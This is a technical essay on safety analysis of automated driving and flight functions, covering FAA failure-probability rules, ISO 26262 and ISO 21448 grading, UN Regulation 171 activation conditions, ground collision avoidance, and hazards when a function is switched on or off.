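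Analysts do not assign a probability to the crew's takeover, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the chance of a crew error. They instead consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and sometimes use a simulator, to check that a crew will notice the warning and can act in time. If so, they count the takeover as certain to succeed. Otherwise, they leave it out of the calculation, and the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. The calculation therefore does not account for a small chance that the takeover fails, such as 1 in 100.

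### Flight hours and active hours

Suppose the function is active for three minutes in a one-hour flight and fails dangerously once in a million active hours. The failure is hazardous, so the target is 10⁻⁷. Three minutes is 0.05 hours, so the probability of a dangerous failure on one flight is 10⁻⁶ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁸.

| Method of counting | Result | Compared with 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Per active hour | 10⁻⁶ | Ten times too high |
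| Per flight hour, averaged over the flight | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Half the limit |
| Per flight, then divided by one hour | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Half the limit |

The last row shows the FAA's rule for failure conditions that matter only in certain phases of flight. The guidance tells applicants not to average the risk over a flight of mean duration. It applies the limit per flight and converts the result to an hourly rate by dividing by one hour, whatever the length of the flight. Applicants therefore don't have to count active hours, although the instruction not to average could suggest that they do. The function in the example passes under this rule.

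The rule matters on longer flights. Suppose a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million active hours and the flight lasts ten hours. The probability per flight is 5 × 10⁻⁹. Averaged over the ten hours, it is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which meets the 10⁻⁹ target. Under the FAA's rule it stays at 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is too high even with the factor of three.

According to MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, a critical article on a personal website, the European regulator EASA divides by the average flight length in these cases too. The article argues that the division is only meant to put short-haul and long-haul aircraft on an equal footing per passenger mile, and that the chance of a failure on a given flight is the same whether the risk is spread over the flight or concentrated in one phase. Both points are correct, but they do not settle how to judge a landing function,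 which runs once per flight. Averaging would allow a much higher chance of failure per landing on a long-haul aircraft than on a short-haul one, so the FAA's rule seems better for landing functions. The question has long been open. MathPages notes that the FAA's 1982 and 1988 circulars each contained a differently worded exception, which a 2002 draft removed.

Neither rule calculates probability per active hour. That is reasonable, since passengers bear the risk of the whole flight and a function that runs for three minutes has less time to harm them. But the safety assessment then depends on the function running for only three minutes. If an airline starts using it for 30 minutes per flight, the probability per flight rises to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the function misses its target, even though the function itself has not changed. Somebody has to record the assumed duration and check it in service.

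The probability of a failure per flight also depends on the number of activations. Suppose the function fails to disengage once in ten million attempts. With one activation per flight, the probability per flight is 10⁻⁷. If the crew splits the same three minutes into ten short activations, the probability rises to 10⁻⁶.

A brief active period also makes the failure rate hard to measure. At three minutes per flight, an airline fleet needs 20 million flights to collect a million active hours, and at the assumed rate, one dangerous failure would occur in that time on average. Learned components have no catalogue of failure rates to use instead, because their errors do not come from worn or broken parts.

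The FAA is stricter about functions that crews use only in rare conditions. An applicant should usually assign a probability of 1 to a condition for which the aircraft is designed, such as landing in very poor visibility. The applicant therefore gets no credit for the rarity of fog when assessing a function that crews need only in thick fog. For some other conditions, the FAA publishes accepted probabilities, such as one flight in 100 for a crosswind above 20 knots during takeoff and landing.

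### Failures that occur while the function is off

The FAA distinguishes the time at risk, when a failure could affect the aircraft, from the exposure time, which runs from one confirmation that a part works to the next. The time at risk for a wrong steering command from the landing function is three minutes, while the exposure time for a disconnect switch that has failed unnoticed may be weeks.

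Suppose the disconnect switch fails once in 100,000 hours and mechanics test it every 100 hours. Just before a test, the chance that it has failed is about 10⁻⁵ × 100, or one in 1,000. An analyst who counted only the three active minutes would get 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 2,000 times too low. The FAA accepts the same limit of one in 1,000 as one way to control hidden failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. It prefers automatic monitoring or a self-test at power-up to scheduled maintenance. Testing the switch before every flight would cut the exposure time from 100 hours to one flight.

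### How HARA grades a hazard

In the terms of ISO 26262, the description of the system that a HARA starts from is the item definition, and a hazard in a particular driving situation, such as a wet motorway at high speed, is a hazardous event. Each hazardous event gets three grades:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and describes how likely the situation is. E1 is very low and E4 is high.
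- **Controllability** runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. Hazardous events below A are labelled QM, for "quality management", which means that the carmaker's ordinary quality process is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table of levels. If no grade is zero, the sum of the three grades determines the level: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

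An event with the worst severity and controllability (S3 and C3) is rated level D at exposure E4 but only level B at E2. An analyst who treats a handover as a rare situation can therefore lower its rating by two levels.

### Is the lower level for a handover justified?

ISO 26262 lets analysts grade exposure by duration or by frequency. E2 means less than 1% of driving time, or a few times a year for most drivers. E4 means more than 10% of driving time, or almost every trip. A ten-second handover at the end of a one-hour motorway trip takes up 0.3% of the time, so it is E2 by duration and its automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) is B. If the handover happens on nearly every trip, it is E4 by frequency and its ASIL is D.

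The right measure depends on the fault. Duration is appropriate for a fault that occurs at a random moment and does harm only if a handover is under way. If a fault is already present but has no effect until the next handover, as with a takeover warning that stopped working a week earlier, the right measure is frequency. Most faults in the warning, the disengage switch or the driver monitor could be of this second kind, so a low grade based on duration is hard to defend for them.

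Some handovers are rare by either measure, for example because they follow an unexpected road closure. If the handover and the fault are independent, there is a sound case for level B, because few drivers will ever be in that situation and carmakers should put their effort where it prevents more injuries. The same reasoning doesn't apply when the fault causes the handover. If a steering network stops recognising the lane in a motorway bend and the function drops out, the situation to grade is driving through the bend, which is common even though drivers seldom have to take over there.

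Analysts can make almost any situation rare by describing it in more detail, as in "a handover, in rain, in a bend, at night". ISO 26262 forbids splitting situations in a way that lowers the integrity level inappropriately, but it leaves analysts to judge what is inappropriate. Drivers who rarely take over may also be worse at it, but analysts cannot record this on the controllability scale if they have already assigned C3, the worst grade.

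### The unmanned protection vehicle

Carmakers rarely publish a HARA. An exception is *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017), which gives every grade and the reason for it. The vehicle is a truck that shields mobile roadworks on the hard shoulder of German motorways. A driver takes it to and from the site, where it follows the work vehicle at up to 12 km/h with nobody on board.

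The truck has four operating modes. A person drives it in Manual Mode. In Follow Mode it stays about 90 metres behind the work vehicle, using its sensors to follow the shoulder. In Coupled Mode it closes to about 10 metres to pass the lanes where traffic joins and leaves the motorway. In Safe Halt it stands still. It enters Safe Halt to switch between the other modes and when it exceeds its limits.

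Stolte and colleagues graded each malfunction separately for each mode, and they treated a change of mode as a function that can fail.

| Mode change | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted, from Manual Mode | The truck brakes in traffic at up to 90 km/h | B |
| Unwanted, from Safe Halt to Manual Mode | With no driver on board, the truck may roll into a traffic lane | B |
| Unwanted, from Safe Halt to Follow or Coupled Mode | The conditions for the mode are not met, so the truck returns to Safe Halt | QM (no hazard) |
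| Unwanted, from Follow or Coupled Mode to Manual Mode | The truck drifts into traffic without a driver | B |
| Unwanted, from Coupled Mode to Safe Halt | The truck stops in a joining or leaving lane, where drivers are ready to brake | QM |
| Fails, from Follow or Coupled Mode to Safe Halt | The truck carries on beyond its limits and may enter a traffic lane | B |

The team rated exposure by frequency. Passing a joining lane takes up little of a working day, but it gets an E4 because it happens on every deployment. If the team had used duration instead, several of the B grades could have fallen to A or QM.

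Some of the highest levels apply when the function is off. Four rows of the full analysis have level D, and two of them concern Manual Mode, when a person is driving. The automation has access to the steering and brakes in the planned design, so the team had to consider that a fault could swerve the truck or lock its wheels at road speed. The only row with level C is also in Manual Mode. An analysis restricted to unmanned operation would have missed all three rows.

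The other two D rows cover steering beyond the specified angle or rate during unmanned operation. In early versions of the analysis, the sensors, control software and actuators all had to meet a high level because any intrusion into the traffic lane was treated the same way. The team then separated steering beyond the specification from steering within it. A limit on the steering angle now has to meet level D, while keeping the truck on the hard shoulder only has to meet level B. With the limit in place, the truck would drift slowly enough for most drivers to avoid it. The safety filter in Have Leash has a similar role for the neural network.

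Some grades have little evidence behind them. The team says it graded severity and controllability purely by expert judgment and based only a few exposure grades on investigations, such as how often vehicles make emergency stops on the shoulder. The grades are also not entirely consistent. If the operator's display shows the wrong mode, the truck may enter the traffic lane, and the team assigned this level A. It justified the grades in nearly the same words as in other rows, but in each of the two scenarios one grade is a step lower than elsewhere. With the usual grades, the display would be at level B.

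The most doubtful grade is the exposure grade for starting Follow Mode with no work vehicle ahead, which could send the truck past the end of the hard shoulder and into traffic. Stolte and colleagues grade this E0 because the operating instructions forbid it, and the result is QM. An instruction makes the mistake less likely but can't prevent it. The result would still be QM with E2, but it would rise to ASIL A with E3.

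### Automated lane centering

In the NHTSA study of lane centering, the analysts identified the five vehicle-level hazards by merging the results of the hazard and operability study with those of STPA. To find causes, they used STPA again, along with a failure mode effects analysis, which starts from the ways each function can fail and works up to the effect on the vehicle. They completed only four of the seven steps in the failure mode effects analysis, because the other three need data from an actual design.

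The study counted a faulty transfer of control between the driver and the system as one of its five hazards, alongside leaving the lane, and not just as a cause of other hazards. It also covered the sensors that check the driver's attention.

| Type of system | Levels for the five hazards |
|---|---|
| Level 1, and Level 2 designs that keep the driver engaged | B to D |
| Level 2 designs in which the driver may stop paying attention | All D |
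| Levels 3 to 5 | All D |

Level D is possible only with S3, E4 and C3, so NHTSA must have given the transfer of control the highest exposure grade for every system in the lower two rows. The analysts probably paired the transfer with common driving situations instead of treating it as a rare situation itself. The table also shows how much the level depends on the driver. Two Level 2 cars with the same steering hardware would still have different requirements if one design let the driver's attention wander.

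The study's analysts assumed that Level 1 and Level 2 systems disengage when the driver is not engaged in driving, as designs on the market did. This is hard to reconcile with their STPA tables, which list disengaging while the driver is not paying attention as an unsafe control action. They cite an owner's manual for a system that may warn the driver and disengage within five seconds, but a warning reduces the danger only if the driver responds in time.

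The study left out perception errors not caused by malfunctioning electronics, such as a camera misreading the lane in poor light. It also left out failures in the steering and brake systems, which separate studies covered. For lane centering that relies on a trained network, perception errors may well be the main concern. NHTSA said these errors needed further analysis. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), from the Volpe center, examines them for a motorway system that also changes lanes.

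### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, a standard published in 2022 on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers perception errors of this kind. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics or software, whereas ISO 21448 deals with hazards from foreseeable misuse and from functions that work as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation. For example, a camera that cannot make out an obstacle against a low sun is still working as designed, so replacing it with a new one of the same type would not help.

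Analysts look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that expose a limit of the function. They grade severity and controllability as in a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). If the event could injure someone and is not controllable in general, they must assess the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion. They must do this even if the exposure grade is low, although how often the event happens still affects the size of the risk.

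ISO 21448 allows several kinds of criterion, such as requiring the automated function to be at least as safe as the system or competent human driver it replaces, or requiring its benefits to outweigh any new risks. Developers then turn the chosen criterion into measurable targets for classes of scenarios and test the function against them in simulation, on a track or on the road.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can treat the same hazard differently. Stolte and colleagues rated the protection vehicle's failure to react to an obstacle on the shoulder as QM under ISO 26262, even when a person is standing between the truck and a stopped vehicle. They expected severe but not fatal injuries (S2), a rare situation (E2), and a person who could easily step aside from such a slow truck (C1). If the detector missed the person without malfunctioning, ISO 21448 would require an assessment of the remaining risk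 for the same severity and controllability.

### AI components with no integrity level

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that engineers often misread QM as "not relevant to safety". Their example is a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception system decides whether the car is on a suitable road. It mistakes an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway and offers the feature to the driver, who accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

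In their HARA, Abbaspour and colleagues rate the unintended activation S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. They add that the event is not relevant to safety because the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. Their SOTIF analysis gives the same severity and controllability, so the remaining risk has to be assessed. They assume, without data, that this risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. The example shows that a QM component can contribute to a collision, but not that the risk is unacceptable.

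Another possible conclusion is that the HARA grades were too low. Raising controllability from C2 to C3 would give ASIL A, and also raising exposure to E4 would give ASIL C. C3 is easy to argue for, because the car has just prompted the driver to let go of the wheel on a road where the feature doesn't work. Abbaspour and colleagues point out that drivers may not know the conditions for safe activation. NHTSA's higher ASILs for Level 2 systems with inattentive drivers also support a higher grade. Higher grades would still not replace the SOTIF analysis, because a HARA covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and the network in this example has no malfunction.

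The paper wrongly states that a hazard with a severity or controllability grade of 1 has no counterpart under ISO 26262. The table it reproduces gives level B to an event graded S3, E4 and C1, and to one graded S1, E4 and C3. The claim holds only when severity and controllability are both graded 1.

For AI components with SOTIF hazards, Abbaspour and colleagues recommend ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles that covers training data, testing and monitoring after release. As a proof of concept, they derive requirements for the component that decides whether the car is on a suitable road. The component must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. The second requirement is much stricter if the component makes five classifications per second, the minimum rate they set for its confidence score, because a 1% error rate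 would then mean 1,800 false classifications in ten hours.

Even that limit of one false classification in ten hours comes to 1,000 per million kilometres at 100 km/h. The paper's example acceptance criterion allows one undesired event over that distance, so the other 999 false classifications would have to do no harm, because the feature was off, the driver declined the offer, or the driver took over in time.

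## What must hold before the function may be switched on?

The simplest activation condition, that the vehicle violates no limit at the moment of activation, is too weak. An aircraft 500 metres from a geofence and flying straight at it at 150 m/s has violated no limit, but it will cross the fence in a little over three seconds because it does not have enough space to turn away.

The function may therefore be switched on only in a state from which at least one series of commands would keep the vehicle within all its limits from then on, using no more bank, braking or steering than the function may command. Control theorists call the full set of such states the viability kernel, though "recoverable states" is a plainer name.

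Pilots can also leave this set without noticing. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* defines "controlled flight into terrain" to include flying a controllable aircraft to a point where no reaction can avoid the ground, for example into a box canyon.

### An aircraft flying at a geofence

The radius of a level turn is v² / (g tan φ), where v is the speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and φ is the bank angle. At 150 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, this gives 22,500 / (9.81 × 1.732), or about 1,320 metres. The aircraft stops approaching the fence after a quarter circle, when it is flying parallel to the fence and has moved one radius closer. If it needs one second to roll into the bank, it covers another 150 metres before turning. Activation closer than about 1,470 metres therefore makes a violation unavoidable.

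An aircraft that approaches the fence at an angle needs less room than one flying straight at it. The minimum distance is r(1 − cos α) + vt sin α, where r is the turn radius, v the speed, t the time to roll in and α the angle between the flight path and the fence.

| Speed | Minimum distance, head-on | Minimum distance, at 30 degrees to the fence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m/s | 690 m | 130 m |
| 150 m/s | 1,470 m | 250 m |
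| 200 m/s | 2,550 m | 420 m |

A fixed rule of 1,500 metres would be barely enough at 150 m/s, much too short at 200 m/s, and needlessly strict for a shallow approach. The check therefore has to include speed and heading as well as distance, whereas Have Leash used only distance. It also depends on assumptions about wind and bank angle, which are easy to overlook. For a head-on approach at 150 m/s, a 15 m/s wind towards the fence adds about 230 metres to the required distance. In still air, limiting the function to 45 degrees of bank increases that distance to about 2,440 metres.

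Checking each limit separately can give the wrong answer. A wingman might have room to turn away from the fence and room to stay clear of the lead aircraft, but the turn that avoids the fence might take it into the lead aircraft. The state is recoverable only if a single series of commands satisfies both limits.

The calculation must also use the abilities of whoever would recover the aircraft. A pilot who pulls 5 g in a level turn at 150 m/s needs a radius of about 470 metres. Allowing the same second to roll in, the pilot could avoid the fence from about 620 metres. Between 620 and 1,470 metres, the pilot can avoid the fence but the function cannot. Each second the pilot takes to react adds 150 metres to the distance the pilot needs.

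A recoverable state guarantees only that suitable commands exist, and a trained network may not choose them. If a safety filter corrects the network, engineers can calculate the set of states from which the filter's commands keep the aircraft within its limits. Without a filter, they need the same set for the network's own commands, which they usually have to estimate by simulation. If 10,000 simulated flights start from randomly chosen states and none violates a limit, the developers can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That bound applies only to the simulator and to the way they chose the starting states.

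### Unsafe ways to activate

Treating "activate" as a control action in STPA gives further conditions. In the illustrative entries below, a "trip" is an automatic switch-off after the function passes a monitored limit.

| The command "activate" is | Example | Activation condition |
|---|---|---|
| Given outside the design conditions | A motorway steering network starts on a road with junctions | The vehicle is inside the design conditions and in a recoverable state |
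| Given when the person believes something else is in control | A driver knocks the switch and thinks the car is still under manual control | The system accepts only a deliberate action and shows who is in control |
| Not given when others rely on it | A safety pilot presses the button, nothing happens, and the pilot relaxes | The person keeps control until the system confirms activation, and a refusal triggers a warning |
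| Given too late | The aircraft passes the check, but the network starts ten seconds later | The system repeats the check at the moment it takes control |
| Repeated after a trip | The crew switches the function back on without knowing why it switched off | The system stays off until someone has found the cause and reset it |

The fourth row matters even when the first check was correct. An aircraft that passes the check at 2,900 metres from the fence is only 1,400 metres away ten seconds later, which is too close.

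After a monitor switches the function off, repeating the ordinary activation checks may not be enough. Suppose a loose connector makes a sensor fail for a moment, and the monitor responds by switching the function off. When the signal returns, every activation condition holds again, so the function could restart and be switched off repeatedly, with a handover each time.

The second row can involve more than one person's belief. Baumgart and Punnekkat's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* gives an example from an STPA of driverless haulers at a quarry. A fleet-control server runs the machines, but a remote operator can ask to take over one of them. The server then sends that machine an "Approve Checkout" command, which switches it to remote control. If a software fault sends this command without a request, the machine may keep moving with no controller connected. If the operator's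 request is sent by accident, the server may hand control of a machine to someone who does not know they have it.

The quarry study found 15 unsafe control actions in a simplified version of this exchange. Baumgart and Punnekkat argue that STPA can still miss problems because it examines one command at a time and the control diagram does not show each machine's state. They want analysts to check separately whether all parties agree on the state and whether the system can reach a safe state. They suggest Petri nets, a mathematical model of states and the transitions between them.

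Their criticism is partly right. An analyst can write "the operator believes the server is in control" into the context of an unsafe control action, so STPA does not exclude such cases. But it does not ensure that the analyst covers them all. If the person's belief, the display and the function can each be "on" or "off", there are eight combinations, and in six of them the three do not all agree.

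### UN Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) makes several of these conditions legal requirements. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries apply. The regulation covers Level 2 systems, which control steering and speed together while the driver remains responsible.

It distinguishes "off" from "on" and divides "on" into active and stand-by. In stand-by, the system does not move the car. Stand-by is "passive" if the system could become active and "inactive" if something, such as a system boundary, prevents it. System boundaries are the limits and conditions within which the manufacturer designed the system to assist, so they resemble an operational design domain.

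The system must be off whenever the driver starts the car, and only a deliberate action by the driver may turn it on. To become active, it must also meet five conditions:

- The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened.
- The system is able to monitor whether the driver is disengaged.
- The system has detected no fault that affects safe operation.
- The system has not detected that it is outside its boundaries.
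- Other required safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking, are working.

Manufacturers have to document any further conditions they add.

The fourth condition is weaker than a requirement to be inside the boundaries, because a system that cannot detect fog would meet the condition in fog. To address this, the regulation requires the manufacturer to list every boundary the system cannot detect and justify to the approval authority why this does not affect safe operation. The manufacturer must also describe what happens if the system stays active beyond a boundary. The second condition has a similar gap, since it requires a working driver monitor but not an attentive driver. Once active, the system must warn a driver who looks away for five seconds while the vehicle is travelling at more than 10 km/h.

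None of the five conditions requires the car to be in a state from which the system can recover safely when it is activated. Suppose a driver activates the system at 120 km/h on a straight road, just before a bend with a radius of 250 metres. For cars, the regulation normally lets manufacturers promise lane keeping only up to a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², which the car reaches at about 99 km/h in this bend. Braking gently at 2 m/s², the car needs about 90 metres to slow to that speed. If the driver activates the system closer to the bend than that, it has to brake harder or enter the bend too fast. The regulation addresses this danger elsewhere by requiring the system to adapt its speed to bends and remain controllable for the driver, but it leaves the manufacturer to decide whether the system should refuse activation.

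The rule about a deliberate action applies to the step from off to on. A driver could therefore turn the system on outside its boundaries, leave it in stand-by, and have it become active later without pressing anything. This is convenient, but it creates the second hazard in the table if the driver has forgotten that the system is on. UNECE requires the system to show its status and manufacturers to prevent rapid switching between stand-by and active. The system also must not resume speed control without driver input after an emergency system has stopped the car.

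If a driver ignores all warnings, the car brings itself to a stop. The manufacturer must block further activation only if prolonged inattention causes this more than once, and the block need last only until the next engine start.

### Conditions that a machine can only estimate

A machine can check some activation conditions by comparing a measurement with a threshold, but it can only estimate from indirect evidence whether others hold.

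| Condition | Evidence | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| **Can check** | | |
| Speed | Speed sensors | Small and known in advance |
| Distance and heading to a geofence | Satellite position and a stored map | Usually small, unless the signal is lost or jammed |
| Sensor health | Self-tests and comparison between sensors | A sensor gives a wrong but plausible value |
| **Can only estimate** | | |
| Weather and road grip | Cameras, temperature, wheel slip | Ice that looks like a wet road |
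| Road type | Map and camera | A parallel road mistaken for the motorway |
| Driver attention | Gaze and hands on the wheel | A driver looks ahead but is thinking of something else |
| Resemblance to the training data | A score for how unusual the input is | A familiar-looking scene that differs in one important detail |

Most of the possible boundaries that UNECE lists, including surface grip, roadworks, fog and light, are in the second group. A proposed amendment shows how regulators try to make one of them easier to check. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a website summary, the proposal defines a "highway-like road" as one with at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between directions, and no crossings or junctions at the same level. The system would have to verify these features for at least 500 metres or 30 seconds before it could stop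 asking drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. It would have to ask again at least seven seconds before such a road ends.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 500 metres in about 14 seconds, which is long enough to filter out a brief misreading by the camera but not a persistent error, such as a map that is out of date for the whole stretch. The concept also met objections in the UN working party, where China's expert said it did not fit the country's road classification and Norway's asked what the safety benefit would be (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*). The working party nevertheless sent the proposal forward for a vote in November 2026.

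For hands-off driving, the estimate of the driver's attention matters most. UNECE acknowledges that driver monitors detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky "Level 2++" technology* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, makes this limitation its main objection to newer amendments. The council argues that better automation makes drivers less attentive, so the estimate becomes less reliable as the feature improves. UN members adopted the amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*.

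Engineers can often derive a conventional controller's design conditions from known limits, such as the range of a camera in fog. For a learned component, the conditions must also reflect where it has been trained and tested, and no sensor measures that directly.

If the component's inputs are a few numbers, such as speed and distance, developers can record the range of each in training and program the system not to start when a value is outside its range. But every value can be in range while the combination is new. Six inputs, each divided into ten intervals, give a million combinations, and training may have covered only a small fraction of them. Camera images are much harder to check because they contain millions of numbers and nobody can list in advance which differences matter.

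Developers therefore often train a second network to judge the road or flag unusual inputs, but this network also makes errors. Suppose drivers try to activate a function 1,000 times, 50 of them outside its design conditions. A check that catches 90% of those 50 attempts and wrongly refuses 2% of the other 950 allows 5 bad activations and blocks 19 good ones. A stricter threshold allows fewer bad activations but blocks more good ones. Drivers who are refused often may also stop trusting the refusals.

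The figure of 90% may not hold in fog or low sun, which can confuse the steering network and the network that checks the road at the same time, particularly if both use the same camera and similar training data. Multiplying their error rates would then understate the risk. It is safer to assume that the function will sometimes start outside its design conditions, as has happened before crashes, and to design the monitoring and fallback for that case. Estimated conditions also need checking the whole time the function is active, because they can change within seconds.

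### Who decides in a highway pilot?

In Yang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, the decision to start belongs to the automation as well as the user. The paper, from the Chinese carmaker FAW and the consultancy OMNEX, applies STPA to a Level 3 highway pilot. Its control structure has three levels:

- The **strategic** controller sets the goal of the trip.
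- The **tactical** controller plans manoeuvres and responds to traffic.
- The **operational** controller steers, accelerates and brakes to follow the planned path.

The user may propose a destination, but the strategic controller can refuse to start. It must not accept a goal unless the vehicle is guaranteed to be able to reach it safely. This applies the idea of a recoverable starting state to a whole trip. No system can guarantee this for an hour of weather and traffic, so the strategic controller has to keep reviewing its decision. It can suggest that the user take over or change the goal to a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop.

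The published analysis does not take this idea much further. Yang and colleagues report 13 hazards and 24 control flows. Their ten example unsafe control actions all concern steering and speed control, although one, providing control when nobody has requested it, could result from an unwanted activation. They exclude strategic-level hazards from the paper's scope. They also call the tactical controller the most critical, but their counts cover only the strategic and operational controllers. The paper is therefore more useful for showing where to put the activation decision than how to analyse it.

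### Functions that switch themselves on

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on fighter aircraft activates itself in an emergency, with no button for the pilot to press. It runs in the background, predicting the aircraft's path and comparing it with a stored terrain map. According to Air Force Reserve Command, when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. It then returns control to the pilot.

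The system cannot wait for a person's permission, because that person may be unconscious. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student F-16 pilot who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. The aircraft fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet before Auto GCAS recovered it.

Three requirements, in order of priority, govern when it may act:

1. **Do no harm.** It must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
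2. **Do not interfere.** It must let the pilot fly low, use weapons and fly in close formation, and act only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must manoeuvre the aircraft away from the ground.

The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to open-source software of this type, explains that preventing collisions comes last among the system's priorities because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them unprotected. This order also means that the software inhibits itself if it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, because a "pull-up" based on a wrong attitude could fly the aircraft into the ground.

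A function that a person switches on should start well inside the set of recoverable states, to leave room for error. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) should instead start close to the edge of that set, because acting too early interferes with the flight, but not so late that the aircraft hits the ground. A wider choice of escape manoeuvres lets it wait longer. Fighters have enough thrust to use a single straight climb. Slower aircraft climb less well but turn more tightly, so their versions also consider climbing turns to the left and right.

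The two kinds of function also need different rules for extreme states. Autopilots normally engage only within set limits of speed, bank and pitch. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the FAA on small civil aircraft, recommends that Auto GCAS should activate even outside those limits, although it is less likely to succeed there. A person usually keeps flying when an ordinary function does not start, but if Auto GCAS does not activate, the aircraft will probably crash, so a poor chance of recovery is better than none. LeClair and colleagues still require a way for the pilot to disconnect it, in case it activates by mistake.

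Giving collision avoidance the lowest priority appears to have done little harm. The US Air Force's tests, which ended in 2010, included 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. By about 2020, the system had saved 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. A count of saves omits cases in which the system wrongly stayed inactive, but the FAA VAIL project reports that F-16s with Auto GCAS had no accidents of this type in more than eight years.

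## Does the function's responsibility end when it is switched off?

A car keeps moving after its driving function is switched off. At 130 km/h it covers 36 metres in the next second, and a person or system has to steer it. The analyst therefore has to decide whether the seconds after the switch-off signal belong in the function's hazard analysis or in another one. "Responsibility" here means the requirements that engineers place on the function, not legal responsibility.

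### Five ways an active period can end

| Ending | Who is in control | State of the vehicle afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Planned hand-back | The function until the person has taken the controls, then the person | Moving normally, at a place known in advance |
| Takeover by the person | The function until the person's steering or braking overrides it; for a moment both may act on the controls | Moving, perhaps halfway through a manoeuvre that the function began |
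| Automatic trip | The function until a monitor detects a violated limit, then at once a backup controller or the person | Close to a limit, for example steeply banked |
| Fault | Nominally the function until something detects the fault, then backup hardware if there is any, otherwise nobody until the person reacts | Moving, with the controls frozen or released and perhaps with fewer working sensors |
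| Fallback to a stop | The function or a separate fallback controller until the vehicle stands still, then nobody, while the brake holds it | Stationary, possibly in a traffic lane |

A fault is the only ending that may leave the vehicle without a working controller before anyone knows the active period is over. In an automatic trip, the person tends to take over just after the neural network's worst commands, because whatever confused the network probably also pushed the vehicle towards the limit that triggers the trip.

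An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to be a safe flight path or another pilot. In a car, the fallback is usually a minimal risk condition, normally a stop. The ISO definition of "fallback", which FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025) reproduces, covers both a person who resumes driving and a system that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. A test report that "the fallback worked" could therefore mean that the driver took over or that the car stopped itself on the hard shoulder.

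### When is the command to deactivate unsafe?

The entries below are illustrations for a car with a learned steering function.

| "Deactivate" is | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | The function releases the steering while the driver is still reaching for the wheel | The function keeps control until the person has it |
| Too late | The function holds on until the motorway has ended, and the car reaches a junction too fast | The warning leaves enough time for a handover or a stop before the limit |
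| Uncommanded | A loose connector switches the function off in a bend | No single fault ends the active period without a backup |
| Refused | The driver steers around a fallen load and the function steers back | A deliberate override always works |
| Given without the person knowing | The driver's knee nudges the wheel, the function switches off, and the driver goes on reading | Every switch-off triggers a warning that continues until the person responds |

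In the STPA handbook's terms, a refusal is a command "not given". An uncommanded switch-off and one the person has not noticed are both commands "given" in the wrong context. For the unnoticed one, that context is the person's mistaken mental model. Bowers and Thomas also found a problem with unclear status when they analyzed the XQ-58A.

The constraints conflict. Suppose the steering sensor records a sudden pull on the wheel. The driver may be avoiding an obstacle, in which case the function must release control immediately. The driver may also have fallen asleep against the wheel, in which case releasing control is the worst response. A higher force threshold protects a sleeping driver but makes it harder for an alert driver to take over. A camera that checks the driver's gaze helps distinguish the two cases, but it also makes mistakes.

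Designers can ease the conflict by splitting the command into steps: the system warns the person, the person takes hold, the system checks that the person is ready, and the system gradually releases the steering. Deactivation then takes several seconds, so analysts who end their analysis "at deactivation" need to specify which moment they mean.

### Two positions on where the analysis ends

On one view, the analysis should end at the switch-off signal. That boundary is easy to find because the log records the signal's time. A supplier of a steering network also has no control over the driver's seat, the warning sounds or the driver's habits, so it cannot meet requirements on them. If the analysis continued past the signal, it would be hard to say where it should stop, since every handover eventually becomes ordinary human driving.

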